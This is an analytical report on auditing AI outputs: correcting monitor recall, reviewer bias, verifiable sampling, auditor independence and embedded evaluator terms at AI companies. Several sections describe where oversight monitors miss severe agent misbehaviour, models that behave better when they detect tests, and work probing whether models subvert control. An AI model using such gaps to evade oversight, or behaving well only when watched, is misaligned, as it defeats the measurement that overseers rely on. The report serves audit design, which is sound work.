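Here F and U are the numbers of flagged and unflagged outputs, and p and q are the shares of each that reviewers find faulty. Suppose the auditor reviews 1,000 outputs from each group and finds 300 faults among the flagged outputs and 2 among the unflagged. The uncorrected recall is 300/302, or 99.3%. At those rates, there are about 6,000 faults among all 20,000 flagged outputs and 1,960 among all 980,000 unflagged outputs, so the corrected recall is 6,000/7,960, or 75.4%. This is the weighting from the previous section, applied to recall instead of prevalence.

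The correction assumes that, within each group, the chance that a case is checked doesn't depend on its true status. If doctors biopsied patients with normal scans because they had lumps, the correction would overestimate the number of missed cancers. An auditor would make the same mistake by reading only the unflagged outputs that users had complained about.

### Selective labels

Researchers studying bail decisions face a harder version of the problem, known as selective labels. They can learn whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge grants release. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting the same problem at a lending company, which had repayment records only for the loans its officers had approved.

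The Begg–Greenes correction can't help here, because no rejected applicant has a repayment record to scale up. Using approved applicants with similar paperwork as stand-ins is risky, since loan officers may have noticed something that never entered the file. Researchers can instead calculate limits by assuming first that every rejected applicant whom the AI would have approved would have defaulted, and then that every one would have repaid.

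Auditing AI outputs is usually easier than the bail case, because someone can still read the unflagged outputs in the log. If the company deletes them, the problem becomes just as hard. The same problem arises when a monitor blocks an AI agent's action, because reviewers can judge whether the action broke a rule but can't observe the damage it would have done.

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes a partial solution from bail research. Courts assign cases to judges almost at random, and lenient judges release some defendants whom stricter ones would have detained, so researchers can see how those defendants behave. An AI company could similarly lower its monitor's threshold on a random share of traffic and have people read the additional flagged outputs. This would reveal faults that the monitor narrowly misses, but not those it scores as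 perfectly safe.

### How uncertain the recall estimate is

The corrected recall of 75% is based on only two faults found in 1,000 unflagged outputs, and chance could easily have produced none or five. The 95% interval for the fault rate runs from about 0.02% to 0.72%, which implies between about 240 and 7,100 missed faults and a recall between 46% and 96%. The table shows how the interval narrows if the auditor reviews more unflagged outputs and keeps finding faults at the same rate.

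| Unflagged outputs reviewed | Faults found | 95% interval for faults missed | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 240 to 7,100 | 46% to 96% |
| 5,000 | 10 | 940 to 3,600 | 62% to 86% |
| 10,000 | 20 | 1,200 to 3,000 | 66% to 83% |
| 50,000 | 100 | 1,600 to 2,400 | 72% to 79% |

These intervals treat the count of 6,000 flagged faults as exact. This is a small simplification, because reviewing 1,000 flagged outputs estimates the count to within about 10%.

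The same fragility affects medical studies. In Cronin and Vickers's example, finding one missed cancer instead of two would raise the scan's estimated sensitivity from 77% to 87%. They also discuss a real study of a cervical cancer test that found no missed cases and so reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. A single missed case would have cut the figure to 70%. In their simulations, 5,000 people were screened and 10% of them were verified. The corrected estimate of how well the test separated sick people from healthy ones was about as precise as an estimate from a study of 100 people who were all verified.

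An auditor can reduce the number of reviews needed by stratifying the unflagged outputs with a second classifier's risk scores. Wei and colleagues tried this on comments in six Reddit communities, looking for personal attacks that moderators had left up, and needed 15% to 42% fewer reviews. The second classifier has to recognise some of what the monitor misses, so a near-copy of the monitor would be of little use.

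The Reddit study also shows why an auditor needs to check the flagged outputs. Estimated recall ranged from 10% in a politics community to 84% in one for legal advice. These figures are upper limits because Wei and colleagues lacked full records of the removed comments and had to assume that every one was a personal attack. The legal advice moderators remove many comments for being off topic, which probably inflates the 84%.

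### OpenAI's recall figures for GPT-5.5

The GPT-5.5 system card gives recall figures for the monitor that grades coding agents' work for misaligned behaviour on a scale from 0 to 4. OpenAI had labelled 21 real internal transcripts as severity 3. The monitor graded each of them ten times and gave a 3 or higher in 97.6% of those attempts. This figure measures recall on the 21 labelled transcripts. Although OpenAI's staff mainly review transcripts that the monitor grades 3 or 4, it should not be read as the share of all severe misbehaviour that reaches a person.

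The sample is too small to support that reading. Grading 21 transcripts ten times each measures how consistent the monitor is, but the sample is still 21 transcripts. Even if the monitor had caught all 21 every time, and they were a random sample of all severe cases, its true recall could be as low as 87%.

A larger set chosen in the same way might not help, because OpenAI could label only transcripts that somebody had already found. Suppose nine-tenths of a company's known cases came from its monitor's own flags, and the rest were a random sample of all faults. If the monitor's true recall were 75%, it would score 97.5% on the known cases. OpenAI's description of the test doesn't explain how it found the 21 transcripts, so we can't tell whether something similar happened. OpenAI was testing an improved monitor, which could still miss cases that an older version had flagged. But recall on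 known cases can't be used to estimate how many others nobody has found.

OpenAI published two less favorable results alongside the 97.6%. On 63 transcripts it had labelled borderline severity 3, the monitor gave a 3 or higher only 69% of the time. Pooling these with the 21 clear cases would give a recall of about 76%, so recall depends heavily on where OpenAI draws the line for "severe".

OpenAI also tested how the monitor might handle a kind of misbehaviour that its instructions don't describe. For each known example, it removed all or nearly all of the description of that category from the instructions and ran the monitor again. The monitor still rated 95% of the severity 3 cases at least 2, but rated fewer than half of them 3. More than half of severe cases of an unfamiliar kind might therefore fall just below the level that people mainly read. The test is useful, and OpenAI deserves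 credit for publishing the result, but it too relies on misbehaviour that someone had recognised.

A random sample of the transcripts graded 0 to 2 would provide the missing evidence, but it would have to be very large. In OpenAI's replay of internal coding tasks, about 1 result in 10,000 was graded 3. If all those grades were correct, a recall of at least 90% would mean the monitor missed no more than 1 severe case in 90,000 results. To establish that by the rule of three, reviewers would have to read about 270,000 transcripts and find no severe cases.

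Sampling the 2s most heavily would be more practical, since 98.2% of the monitor's grades on the borderline transcripts were 2 or higher. OpenAI says it is developing further stages that pick out unusual cases from the 1s and 2s. These should find more misbehaviour, but estimating recall would still require randomly sampling some outputs from every grade, including 0.

### Whether the mix of cases changes reviewers' judgements

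Psychologists have good evidence that people judge an output differently depending on what else is in the queue. The calculations so far don't account for this.

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from purple to blue, and asked whether each was blue. When blue dots became rare, people started to count as blue some purplish dots they had earlier rejected. The same thing happened with threatening faces and unethical research proposals. Warning people that blue dots would become rarer didn't stop it, nor did paying them to be consistent. When the researchers made blue dots more common, people's idea of blue narrowed.

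If AI reviewers behave this way, they will become stricter as a model improves, so their fault counts will understate the improvement. The reviewers may also be stricter with a batch of unflagged outputs, where real faults are rare, than with a batch of flagged ones.

Later experiments have reproduced the colour effect but suggest that it depends on the conditions. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) reports a preregistered repeat of the experiment, with 51 people in the analysis. People again widened their idea of blue when they got no feedback, but narrowed it when the researchers told them after each dot whether they were right. A 2025 conference abstract, *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, reports two more experiments that reproduced the colour shift.

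A replication of a related study, however, found no significant effect. In 2024, Transparent Replications, a project that repeats psychology experiments, tested 201 participants to see whether women became more likely to judge ambiguous bodies overweight as thin bodies became more common. The project blamed the original design, which it had copied, for showing too few ambiguous bodies, so the result is weak evidence against the effect.

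People whose job is to find rare problems often make the opposite mistake and overlook them. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%. They knew the second round was a study, so the rarity of cancer may not explain the whole difference.

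Experience might affect whether people miss fractures or report ones that aren't there. In *Hip fracture or not?*, Zhang, Hung and colleagues (2023) found that when fractures were rare, specialists became more reluctant to report one, while less experienced medical staff became more willing to. The difference between these two shifts was only just statistically significant, and neither shift was significant on its own.

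None of these experiments used AI outputs, so they can't show which way people's judgement will shift when they review them. Reviewers who get no feedback resemble the participants in Levari and colleagues' experiments, but searching a long agent transcript for one bad action is more like a radiologist's task.

Either mistake could distort the estimate of recall. Suppose reviewers overlook 12% of the faults in flagged outputs and 30% of those in unflagged ones, as the radiologists did in the two settings. In the million-output example, they would count the equivalent of 5,280 flagged faults and 1,372 unflagged ones, and would estimate recall at 79% when it is really 75%. If they found every fault but also wrongly marked one in 500 sound unflagged outputs as faulty, their estimate of the faults the monitor missed would be twice the true number, and estimated recall would fall to about 61%.

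### Mixing the outputs and hiding the flags

An auditor can reduce these problems by putting flagged and unflagged outputs in one queue and hiding which is which:

1. Draw random samples of flagged and unflagged outputs, and keep each output's flag and chance of selection in a file that reviewers can't see.
2. Add some outputs whose correct verdict is already known, both faulty and sound.
3. Shuffle everything, and remove the monitor's scores and explanations and any user complaints.
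4. Have two people judge each output independently, and a third settle disagreements.
5. Restore the flags and calculate recall with the weights.

Mixing the two groups makes reviewers more likely to apply the same standard to both. If they overlook 30% of the faults in each group, the estimated recall stays at 75% because the errors cancel, but the estimated prevalence will be 30% too low. With 1,000 outputs from each group, about 15% of the queue would be faulty. Keeping that share roughly constant across audits should also stop reviewers' standards from drifting as faults become rarer in real use.

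Shuffling matters because one case can influence how a reviewer judges the next. *Modeling sequential context effects in diagnostic interpretation of screening mammograms* cites research in which experienced pathologists' reading of a cervical smear depended partly on the smear before it.

The outputs with known verdicts are used to measure how often reviewers make each kind of mistake. Evans and colleagues suggest inserting known cases as a routine check on radiologists. In an AI audit, the known faulty outputs are ones that somebody has already found, so they may be easier to spot than the faults still hidden in the log. The miss rate measured on them is therefore better treated as a minimum than as an exact value.

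Even when the monitor's flags are hidden, reviewers can still call a sound output faulty. With only two faults among 1,000 unflagged outputs, one mistaken verdict could move the estimated recall from 75% to 86% or 67%. A specialist should therefore recheck the outputs that reviewers called faulty and a random selection of those they passed, without seeing the reviewers' verdicts. Rechecking only the outputs called faulty would catch false alarms but miss the faults that reviewers overlooked, just as reviewing only flagged outputs misses the faults that the monitor overlooked.

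Blinding has practical limits. Some flagged outputs are so suspicious that a reviewer will guess why they are in the queue. Urgent alerts also can't wait a week in a shuffled queue. A company can send them to its response team at once, then add a random sample of all flagged outputs, urgent or not, to the blind queue for different people to judge.

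## Keeping the audited company from steering the sample

A company can influence the result of an audit even if every output it hands over is genuine. It controls the log, and often the timing, the choice of auditor and the published report.

| What the company may control | How it could use this | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Which logs exist | Stop logging a product, or delete records early | Log every output as the model produces it, and compare the total with independent counts |
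| Which logs it hands over | Leave out awkward users, products or conversations | Fix the full list before the draw, and count missing records against the company |
| When the draw happens | Remove bad outputs once it knows what the auditor will read, or redraw until the sample looks good | Draw in public after the company has fixed the list, and allow one draw per audit |
| Who reviews | Hire a lenient auditor or drop a strict one | Have someone else assign and pay the auditor, and recheck some of the work |
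| What the public sees | Release only the flattering audits | Register each audit before the draw, with a date for publishing the result |

The first two rows are at issue in the copyright case over 20 million ChatGPT conversations. In July 2026 the newspapers suing OpenAI asked the court to penalise the company for how it handled the sample. They allege that OpenAI kept deleting conversations after the parties had agreed on the sample, and had to replace more than a million of those selected (News Plaintiffs, 2026). It replaced another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. The newspapers say the final sample under-represents conversations in which ChatGPT looked up their articles on the web. OpenAI replied that the newspapers were seeking an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026).

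The replacements make up at least 8.7% of the sample. If the lost conversations were twice as likely as the rest to contain newspaper text, replacing them with typical ones would make the measured rate about 8% too low. If they were ten times as likely, it would be 44% too low. The newspapers can't tell which case is closer to the truth without reading the lost conversations.

### How election officials draw a sample

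Election officials already have a way to draw a sample they can't steer. In a risk-limiting audit, they check randomly chosen paper ballots by hand to test whether the reported winner won. The risk limit is the largest chance they accept of letting a wrong result stand.

Officials first complete a ballot manifest, which IFES's *Risk-Limiting Audits* (2021) defines as a log of where and how the ballots are stored. They then draw a random number called the seed. In Orange County, California, members of the public help make the seed by rolling ten-sided dice. The county Registrar of Voters' *Risk Limiting Audit Random Seed* gives one result, 92657835917072365834. A public program turns the seed and the manifest into a list of ballots to pull, so any observer can run it and get the same list. Officials can't rearrange the manifest to suit the seed, because they finished it before anyone rolled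 the dice.

These samples can be very small. The statistician Stark calculates that auditors could confirm a presidential result in California at a 5% risk limit with about 70 ballots, if the reported results are accurate. His method compares individual ballots with records derived from precinct totals. Recounting whole batches would take about 26,700 ballots. AI auditors will probably need more than 70 outputs, because they are usually measuring how often a rare fault occurs rather than confirming who won by a wide margin.

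Voters mark paper ballots, so the ballots are evidence independent of the machines that count them. AI outputs lack this independence because the company's system produces both the outputs and the log.

### The same order for a company's log

Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, adapt this routine to private digital records. Their protocol, called NoCherry, has six steps:

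1. The company computes a *hash* of every record in its log. A hash is a short string that a standard formula calculates from a file. Changing one letter of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one.
2. It mixes a secret random value, called a *salt*, into each hash. Without the salt, an outsider could guess a short reply such as "Yes", hash the guess and see whether it was on the list.
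3. It signs the list of salted hashes, along with the number of records and the share to be sampled. This signed list is the *commitment*. Several independent servers record when it arrived and sign receipts.
4. A *randomness beacon* then supplies the seed. The beacon is a network of computers that jointly publish an unpredictable number every three seconds. NoCherry uses a number due between three and six seconds after the company signs.
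5. The auditor puts the seed and the commitment into a public formula, which gives the list of records to review. Anyone else who does this will get the same list.
6. The company hands over those records and their salts. The auditor hashes each record again and compares it with the commitment. If the company fails to produce a selected record, it fails the audit.

Hashing 100,000 records to commit to them took only 200 milliseconds on a laptop, not counting the time to retrieve old conversations from storage. The list needs about 67 bytes per record, or 67 gigabytes for a billion outputs. Karamuk and colleagues suggest shortening it with a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash represents the whole list. They have tested the protocol on local servers but not yet in a real audit.

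If an auditor wants to read a larger share of the outputs that a monitor flagged, the company also has to commit to separate lists of flagged and unflagged outputs before the draw. Otherwise, it could later move a bad output into the group with the lower chance of review.

The same order can protect other kinds of audit. *OVIG* (2026) applies it to AI training. The provider first commits to evidence of how it trained a model, and a committee then repeats parts of the training that are chosen at random after that commitment.

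### What the draw can't prove

When every check succeeds, the auditor knows that the company committed to its list before anyone could predict the sample and that the records haven't changed since, but not whether the list is complete.

In the earlier example of a million outputs, 0.796% were faulty. Suppose the company leaves out the 20,000 outputs its monitor flagged and commits to the other 980,000. All the hashes and signatures will be valid, but an honest auditor will estimate the fault rate at 0.2%. Karamuk and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Election officials handle a similar problem with a separate compliance audit, which checks whether the ballots and their records are complete enough to rely on.

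An AI auditor could compare the number of committed records with totals that the company can't easily change, such as customers' bills. The auditor could also use the product as an ordinary customer, save the replies, and later ask the company to show where they appear in the commitment. If the company had left out 2% of its outputs, and the auditor's replies were as likely as anyone's to be left out, checking 150 replies would give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. The auditor would find none missing if the company had left out only outputs that the monitor flagged and the auditor had asked only harmless questions that the monitor never flags.

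If the company sent users a receipt for each reply, they could prove that an output was missing from the log. *IMMACULATE* (2026) describes a similar system, which sends each user a commitment to details of the model's computation along with the reply. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) describes receipts for individual policy decisions by AI systems, but its software has no public service through which outsiders could compare them. Without such a service, a company might show different logs to different people.

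Frequent commitments also help, because a company that commits to its log every hour has to decide within the hour what to leave out, usually before anyone has complained. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) recommends a log that allows only additions and makes any later deletion or change detectable.

The company could also cheat by repeating the draw. It could register several versions of the same list with different salts, each of which would produce a different sample. Suppose 10 of 1,000 records are bad and the auditor reads 100. A single draw has a 35% chance of missing all ten. With five draws, there is an 88% chance that at least one misses all ten, and the company could submit that one.

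To prevent this, the company and the auditor agree on a name for the audit in advance, and each server accepts only one list under that name. The auditor then checks directly with the servers which list they hold, so the company can't abandon an unlucky draw and blame a technical fault. This works as long as at least one of the required servers is honest and the company can't start again under another identity. A public register of these names would also show which audits a company had started but never published.

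### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Even a perfect sample is of little use if the reviewer has a reason to overlook faults. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to submit yearly environmental audits and hired the auditors themselves. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. At that price, some auditors probably weren't taking all the pollution measurements.

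Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants with the state's pollution regulator. They randomly chose about half the plants for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the average cost of the work.
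- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely auditors' readings matched these checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported readings as within the legal limit 29% of the time, often putting them just below it. The new system reduced such false reports by 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from using better firms.

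The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives as 28%, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015, using software so that neither the auditors nor the regulator could choose who audited whom.

The experiment tested all four parts together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Random assignment does little if the fee is too low to pay for measurements, and rechecking does little if auditors still need a reputation for leniency to get hired.

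The researchers warn that their results may not apply to other industries, and AI is a difficult case because so few organisations are qualified to audit it. The Gujarat experiment could draw on 42 audit firms in its first year and 34 in its second. If only four auditors were qualified, random assignment would give a company the same auditor in consecutive years a quarter of the time. Auditors might also hope for research access or other work from the companies they judge, and a fixed audit fee wouldn't prevent that.

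Independent payment and rechecking need fewer organisations, since two teams are enough for one to regrade a random 20% of the other's sample. This check could be more reliable than Gujarat's in one respect, because the second team would read exactly the same outputs, while pollution can change between visits. But instruments can measure the true level of pollution, whereas careful reviewers can disagree about whether a reply is harmful. Paying auditors for agreement could encourage them to guess what the other team will say, so it would be safer to base any bonus on hidden test cases with clear answers.

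The effect on behaviour may be the hardest part to reproduce. Gujarat's plants presumably cut pollution because the regulator could use honest reports to fine them or shut them down. If nothing happens to an AI company after a bad audit, honest reports may not improve its system.

### Systems that behave well only for the auditor

Plants in Gujarat knew when the auditor would visit, so they could run their pollution controls properly that day. An AI company that recognises an auditor's questions could similarly make its model behave better when answering them. Some models may also behave better without any instruction from the company, because they can detect when they are being tested.

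Japanese regulators seem to have met this problem with Meta's Ad Library, a public database of advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. According to internal documents seen by Reuters and reported in Carrier Management (2025), Meta realised that the regulators were searching the library as a "simple test" of how well the company dealt with scams. Its staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese users used most often to find scam ads. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) report in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* that Meta repeatedly ran those searches and deleted the scam ads it found.

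Meta denied trying to mislead anyone. Its spokesperson said that fewer scam ads in the library meant fewer on the platform, according to Identity Week's *Meta removes discoverable scam ads from regulators view according to Reuters*. Deleting the ads protected users from those scams. But once Meta had focused on the searches regulators used, those searches no longer gave a fair estimate of how many other scams remained.

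Godinot and colleagues calculate how few answers a company would have to change to pass an audit it should fail. Suppose an auditor asks a system to approve or reject 400 applicants, 200 from each of two groups. If the difference between the groups' approval rates is one percentage point above the limit, the company can pass by changing two answers. The auditor can check some answers against ones obtained independently, for example through the public product. But checking 50 of the 400 would expose the cheating only 22% of the time, even if the company couldn't tell which 50 would be checked.

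Their remedy is to make the company answer many more questions than the audit will use. The auditor then retrieves the answers it needs through private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that hides its selection from the company. If the company had to answer 4,000 questions and changed only two answers, both would fall outside the auditor's sample of 400 about 81% of the time. To be confident of passing, the company would have to change many more answers, which would make it easier to catch. Godinot and colleagues prove that this method raises the number of changes needed, but detection is still probabilistic.

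The company still knows that all 4,000 questions belong to an audit. It could answer them with a better-behaved model than the one it gives customers. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) includes this possibility in its definition of manipulation-proof auditing. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) explains how a company can commit to a model during the audit and later prove that customers' answers come from the same one. In that paper's procedure, the company sees the audit data before it commits, so it could choose a model to suit the data. Making it commit first would prevent this.

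In the worst case, the company recognises every audit question and sees them all before answering any. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Godinot et al., 2025) concludes that the auditor then needs to know in advance which answers are plausible, and that this knowledge helps only if the company doesn't know exactly what the auditor expects.

Much of this research concerns systems far simpler than a chatbot. In a case study on detecting dishonest answers, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) used models that sort inputs described by five numbers into two classes. If such a model gives two different answers to the same question, something is wrong, but a chatbot's answers can vary even when nothing is wrong, so an auditor would have to compare fault rates over many replies.

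Another approach is to hide the auditor. In *IMMACULATE*, the auditor asks questions as an ordinary user and identifies itself only after receiving the replies. It then demands proof that the replies came from the promised model. The company can't alter its evidence because it committed to the computation when it replied. This can show that the company ran the promised model, but not that the model behaves well. The method fails if an unusual account or style of question reveals the auditor.

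Sampling conversations that have already happened is better for measuring faults in ordinary use. Users received the replies before anyone drew the sample, so the company can't improve them for the auditor. It could get a better result only by tampering with the log or by giving all users better replies.

### Companies' reasons for limiting access

Privacy is the strongest objection. In the copyright case, OpenAI (2025) argued that it should not have to hand over 20 million private conversations when the newspapers conceded that more than 99.99% were unrelated to their claims. An auditor estimating a fault rate needs unrelated conversations too, but a few thousand are usually enough. If the company has made a cryptographic commitment to its full set of conversations, it reveals only salted hashes of the rest.

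Removing private details can protect the users whose conversations are selected, but the audited company shouldn't be free to decide how much to remove. OpenAI made more than 19 billion redactions to the 20 million conversations, and says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that it meant to remove personal and other private information. The judge called the result "unusable", and OpenAI later supplied a version with fewer redactions. A neutral party could make the redactions after the draw and restore a passage when a reviewer can't judge the reply without it.

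Alternatively, reviewers could read the originals on secure computers that prevent copying. The newspapers inspected OpenAI's training data under similar restrictions and complained of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. They also said that OpenAI's engineers had erased their search results. OpenAI says this followed a change to the setup that the newspapers had requested, and that the newspapers could run the searches again. Having an independent party host the computers would make such disputes less likely.

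Users' right to delete their conversations is harder to reconcile with an audit. OpenAI fought a court order to keep deleted chats, saying that users should control them. A company could delete the text but keep its hash, date and monitor flag, which would let an auditor count the deletions and calculate how much they might change the result. OpenAI has also told the court that it keeps conversations for 30 days after they are marked for deletion, so a weekly draw could include some of them, though the company should ask users' permission first.

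Companies also have security reasons for limiting access. A stolen copy of a model would be valuable, and a published list of successful attacks could help criminals. But auditors can review outputs without a copy of the model. They can publish the fault rate immediately and withhold the prompts that caused dangerous replies until the company has fixed the problem. The company needs a way to request such delays, but it shouldn't be able to remove those failures from the fault rate.

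Auditors sometimes need trade secrets, such as a system's hidden instructions, to explain why an output was wrong. Under the proposal for auditing grant evaluations, the model would run inside secure hardware, which would sign a record of the model, instructions and output. Outsiders could then check, without seeing the model, that the approved versions were used. As Godinot and colleagues point out, they would have to trust the hardware's manufacturer. The signed record also would not show whether the approved instructions were any good, but a reviewer could read those under a confidentiality agreement.

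## What auditors of AI companies can now select and publish

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside the companies and read internal records. These evaluators see far more than the public does, and several have the right to say when the company's redactions affected their conclusions. But none of the terms described below requires a random sample of a system's outputs, and OpenAI decides which records its evaluators can search. European law comes closer to requiring representative samples, though mainly for online platforms.

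### Terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic compares the researchers to the inspectors whom regulators station inside large banks.

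A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit lab that studies how AI models behave) and Goodfire (a company that analyses models' internal workings).

| Evaluator | Who decides what to examine | Main records | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR, with access close to that of Anthropic's risk teams | Internal tools and discussions with staff | Anthropic can't block a report but can redact narrow categories, such as customer data |
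| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI chose one training run, and METR sets priorities within it | Transcripts from training and tests, and monitoring records | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | OpenAI selects the models and data, and Apollo tests four claims | Training data, test results and behaviour that monitors flagged | As for METR, plus limits on using what employees say |
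| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI approves the initial access and any additions | Selected internal tests, and transcripts from training and testing | Redactions, and no results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Goodfire and OpenAI, working together on a training run | The model's internal workings | Goodfire publishes some findings, but mainly serves OpenAI's researchers |

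METR has the most freedom of the four at OpenAI. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, under which METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for what it does. METR can design its own searches and experiments within that run, and could use a random sample of the transcripts to estimate how often the model misbehaved. The estimate would not cover OpenAI's other training runs, but the largest run is a sensible place to look for new kinds of misbehaviour.

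Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the means of aligning and controlling them. One claim they will assess is that models have not attempted this during use inside OpenAI. No feasible sample could prove that claim. Even if Apollo read 3,000 randomly chosen records of internal agent runs and found no attempts, up to one in every 1,000 runs could still contain one.

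For the first stage, OpenAI has promised Apollo access to its monitoring systems and to behaviour those systems flagged. To estimate what the monitors missed, Apollo would also need a random sample of unflagged runs.

Transluce's six-week pilot begins in December 2026 and covers OpenAI's own tests for faults such as deception and manipulation. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will read selected tests and a large number of transcripts, and can ask for more, which OpenAI may refuse. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. OpenAI still controls the sample, but readers will be able to see where that control might have mattered.

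The pilot's restriction on publishing findings about models used only inside OpenAI is more serious. If Transluce found that a released model rarely deceived its testers and an internal one often did, it could publish only the first result. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report, so a body with oversight would know about both results.

Apollo faces a similar problem with interviews. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo as explaining that it can't publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects OpenAI from mistaken rumours, but it could also keep a true, inconvenient remark private. Apollo may still say that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

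OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive, and Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz also concludes that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise, but he praises the choice of evaluators and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them. Evaluators can find important faults in six weeks with selected records, but they can't reliably estimate how common those faults are across the company.

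OpenAI says these first assessments focus on training and internal use, so they won't measure how often its customers receive faulty replies. The closest recent arrangement is the trial in which Anthropic let teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR ask questions about real conversations with Claude. Anthropic drew the samples, paid for the analysis and reviewed every group of results before passing it on. For METR, it chose a period that included a model release so that METR could compare Claude Code use before and after it. A study of ordinary use might need a longer or quieter period.

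### Money and other sources of influence

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, which avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, though companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. In August 2026, METR reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months. Transluce isn't taking payment for its pilot either, but OpenAI is covering the computing costs and providing equipment and desks.

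Other evaluators may work on different terms. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. Anthropic acknowledged that independent evaluation has no settled funding system, and that there is no standard for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Under its own criteria, evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially.

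Refusing payment doesn't make an evaluator fully independent, because the company can still withhold access next time. METR has been unusually open about this pressure. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared internal models and other private information. METR wrote that its need for good working relationships affected the project's design and how hard it resisted redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main conclusions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

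Leaving out a weak and irrelevant claim is normal editing. But if METR applied a stricter standard to unflattering claims than to flattering ones, the published evidence would make the companies look better than all the evidence METR saw would. Readers can't tell from the published claims whether this happened. The risk was similar in Gujarat, where plants paid their own auditors, though the pressure on METR came from its need for access.

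Companies could also leave the project without METR naming them, at any time before they approved the use of their private information. If six companies had joined and the two with the most worrying evidence had left, readers would have seen the same list of four. There is no evidence that this happened, but readers would have no evidence of a silent exit anyway. A public register of assessments, with each company's name entered at the start, would let readers see which companies had left. It might also discourage companies from joining, which is presumably why METR allowed unnamed exits in a pilot.

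The terms had still improved in one respect, because no company had the right to approve the four-company report. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made minor edits after their comments. But OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's (2026) post on its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, published that June. The terms differ from one project to the next, so a report's date is a poor guide to its independence.

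In METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, Anthropic wrote the argument and METR judged whether the evidence supported it. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared an unredacted version of the report and other material. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists some of the material METR had seen by then, including five passages missing from the public version of the sabotage report, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

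This arrangement can expose bad reasoning, but the reviewer starts from evidence the company selected. In its original review of the research-automation section, METR found the evidence inadequate to support Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low. METR accepted the conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, so a reviewer confined to Anthropic's evidence would probably not have accepted it.

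### What the law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act has the most detailed rules. It requires annual independent audits of online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The rules cover an AI product only if it is one of these services or part of one. The company hires and pays the auditor, but Article 37 bans fees that depend on the result and stops a company from using the same auditor for more than ten consecutive years.

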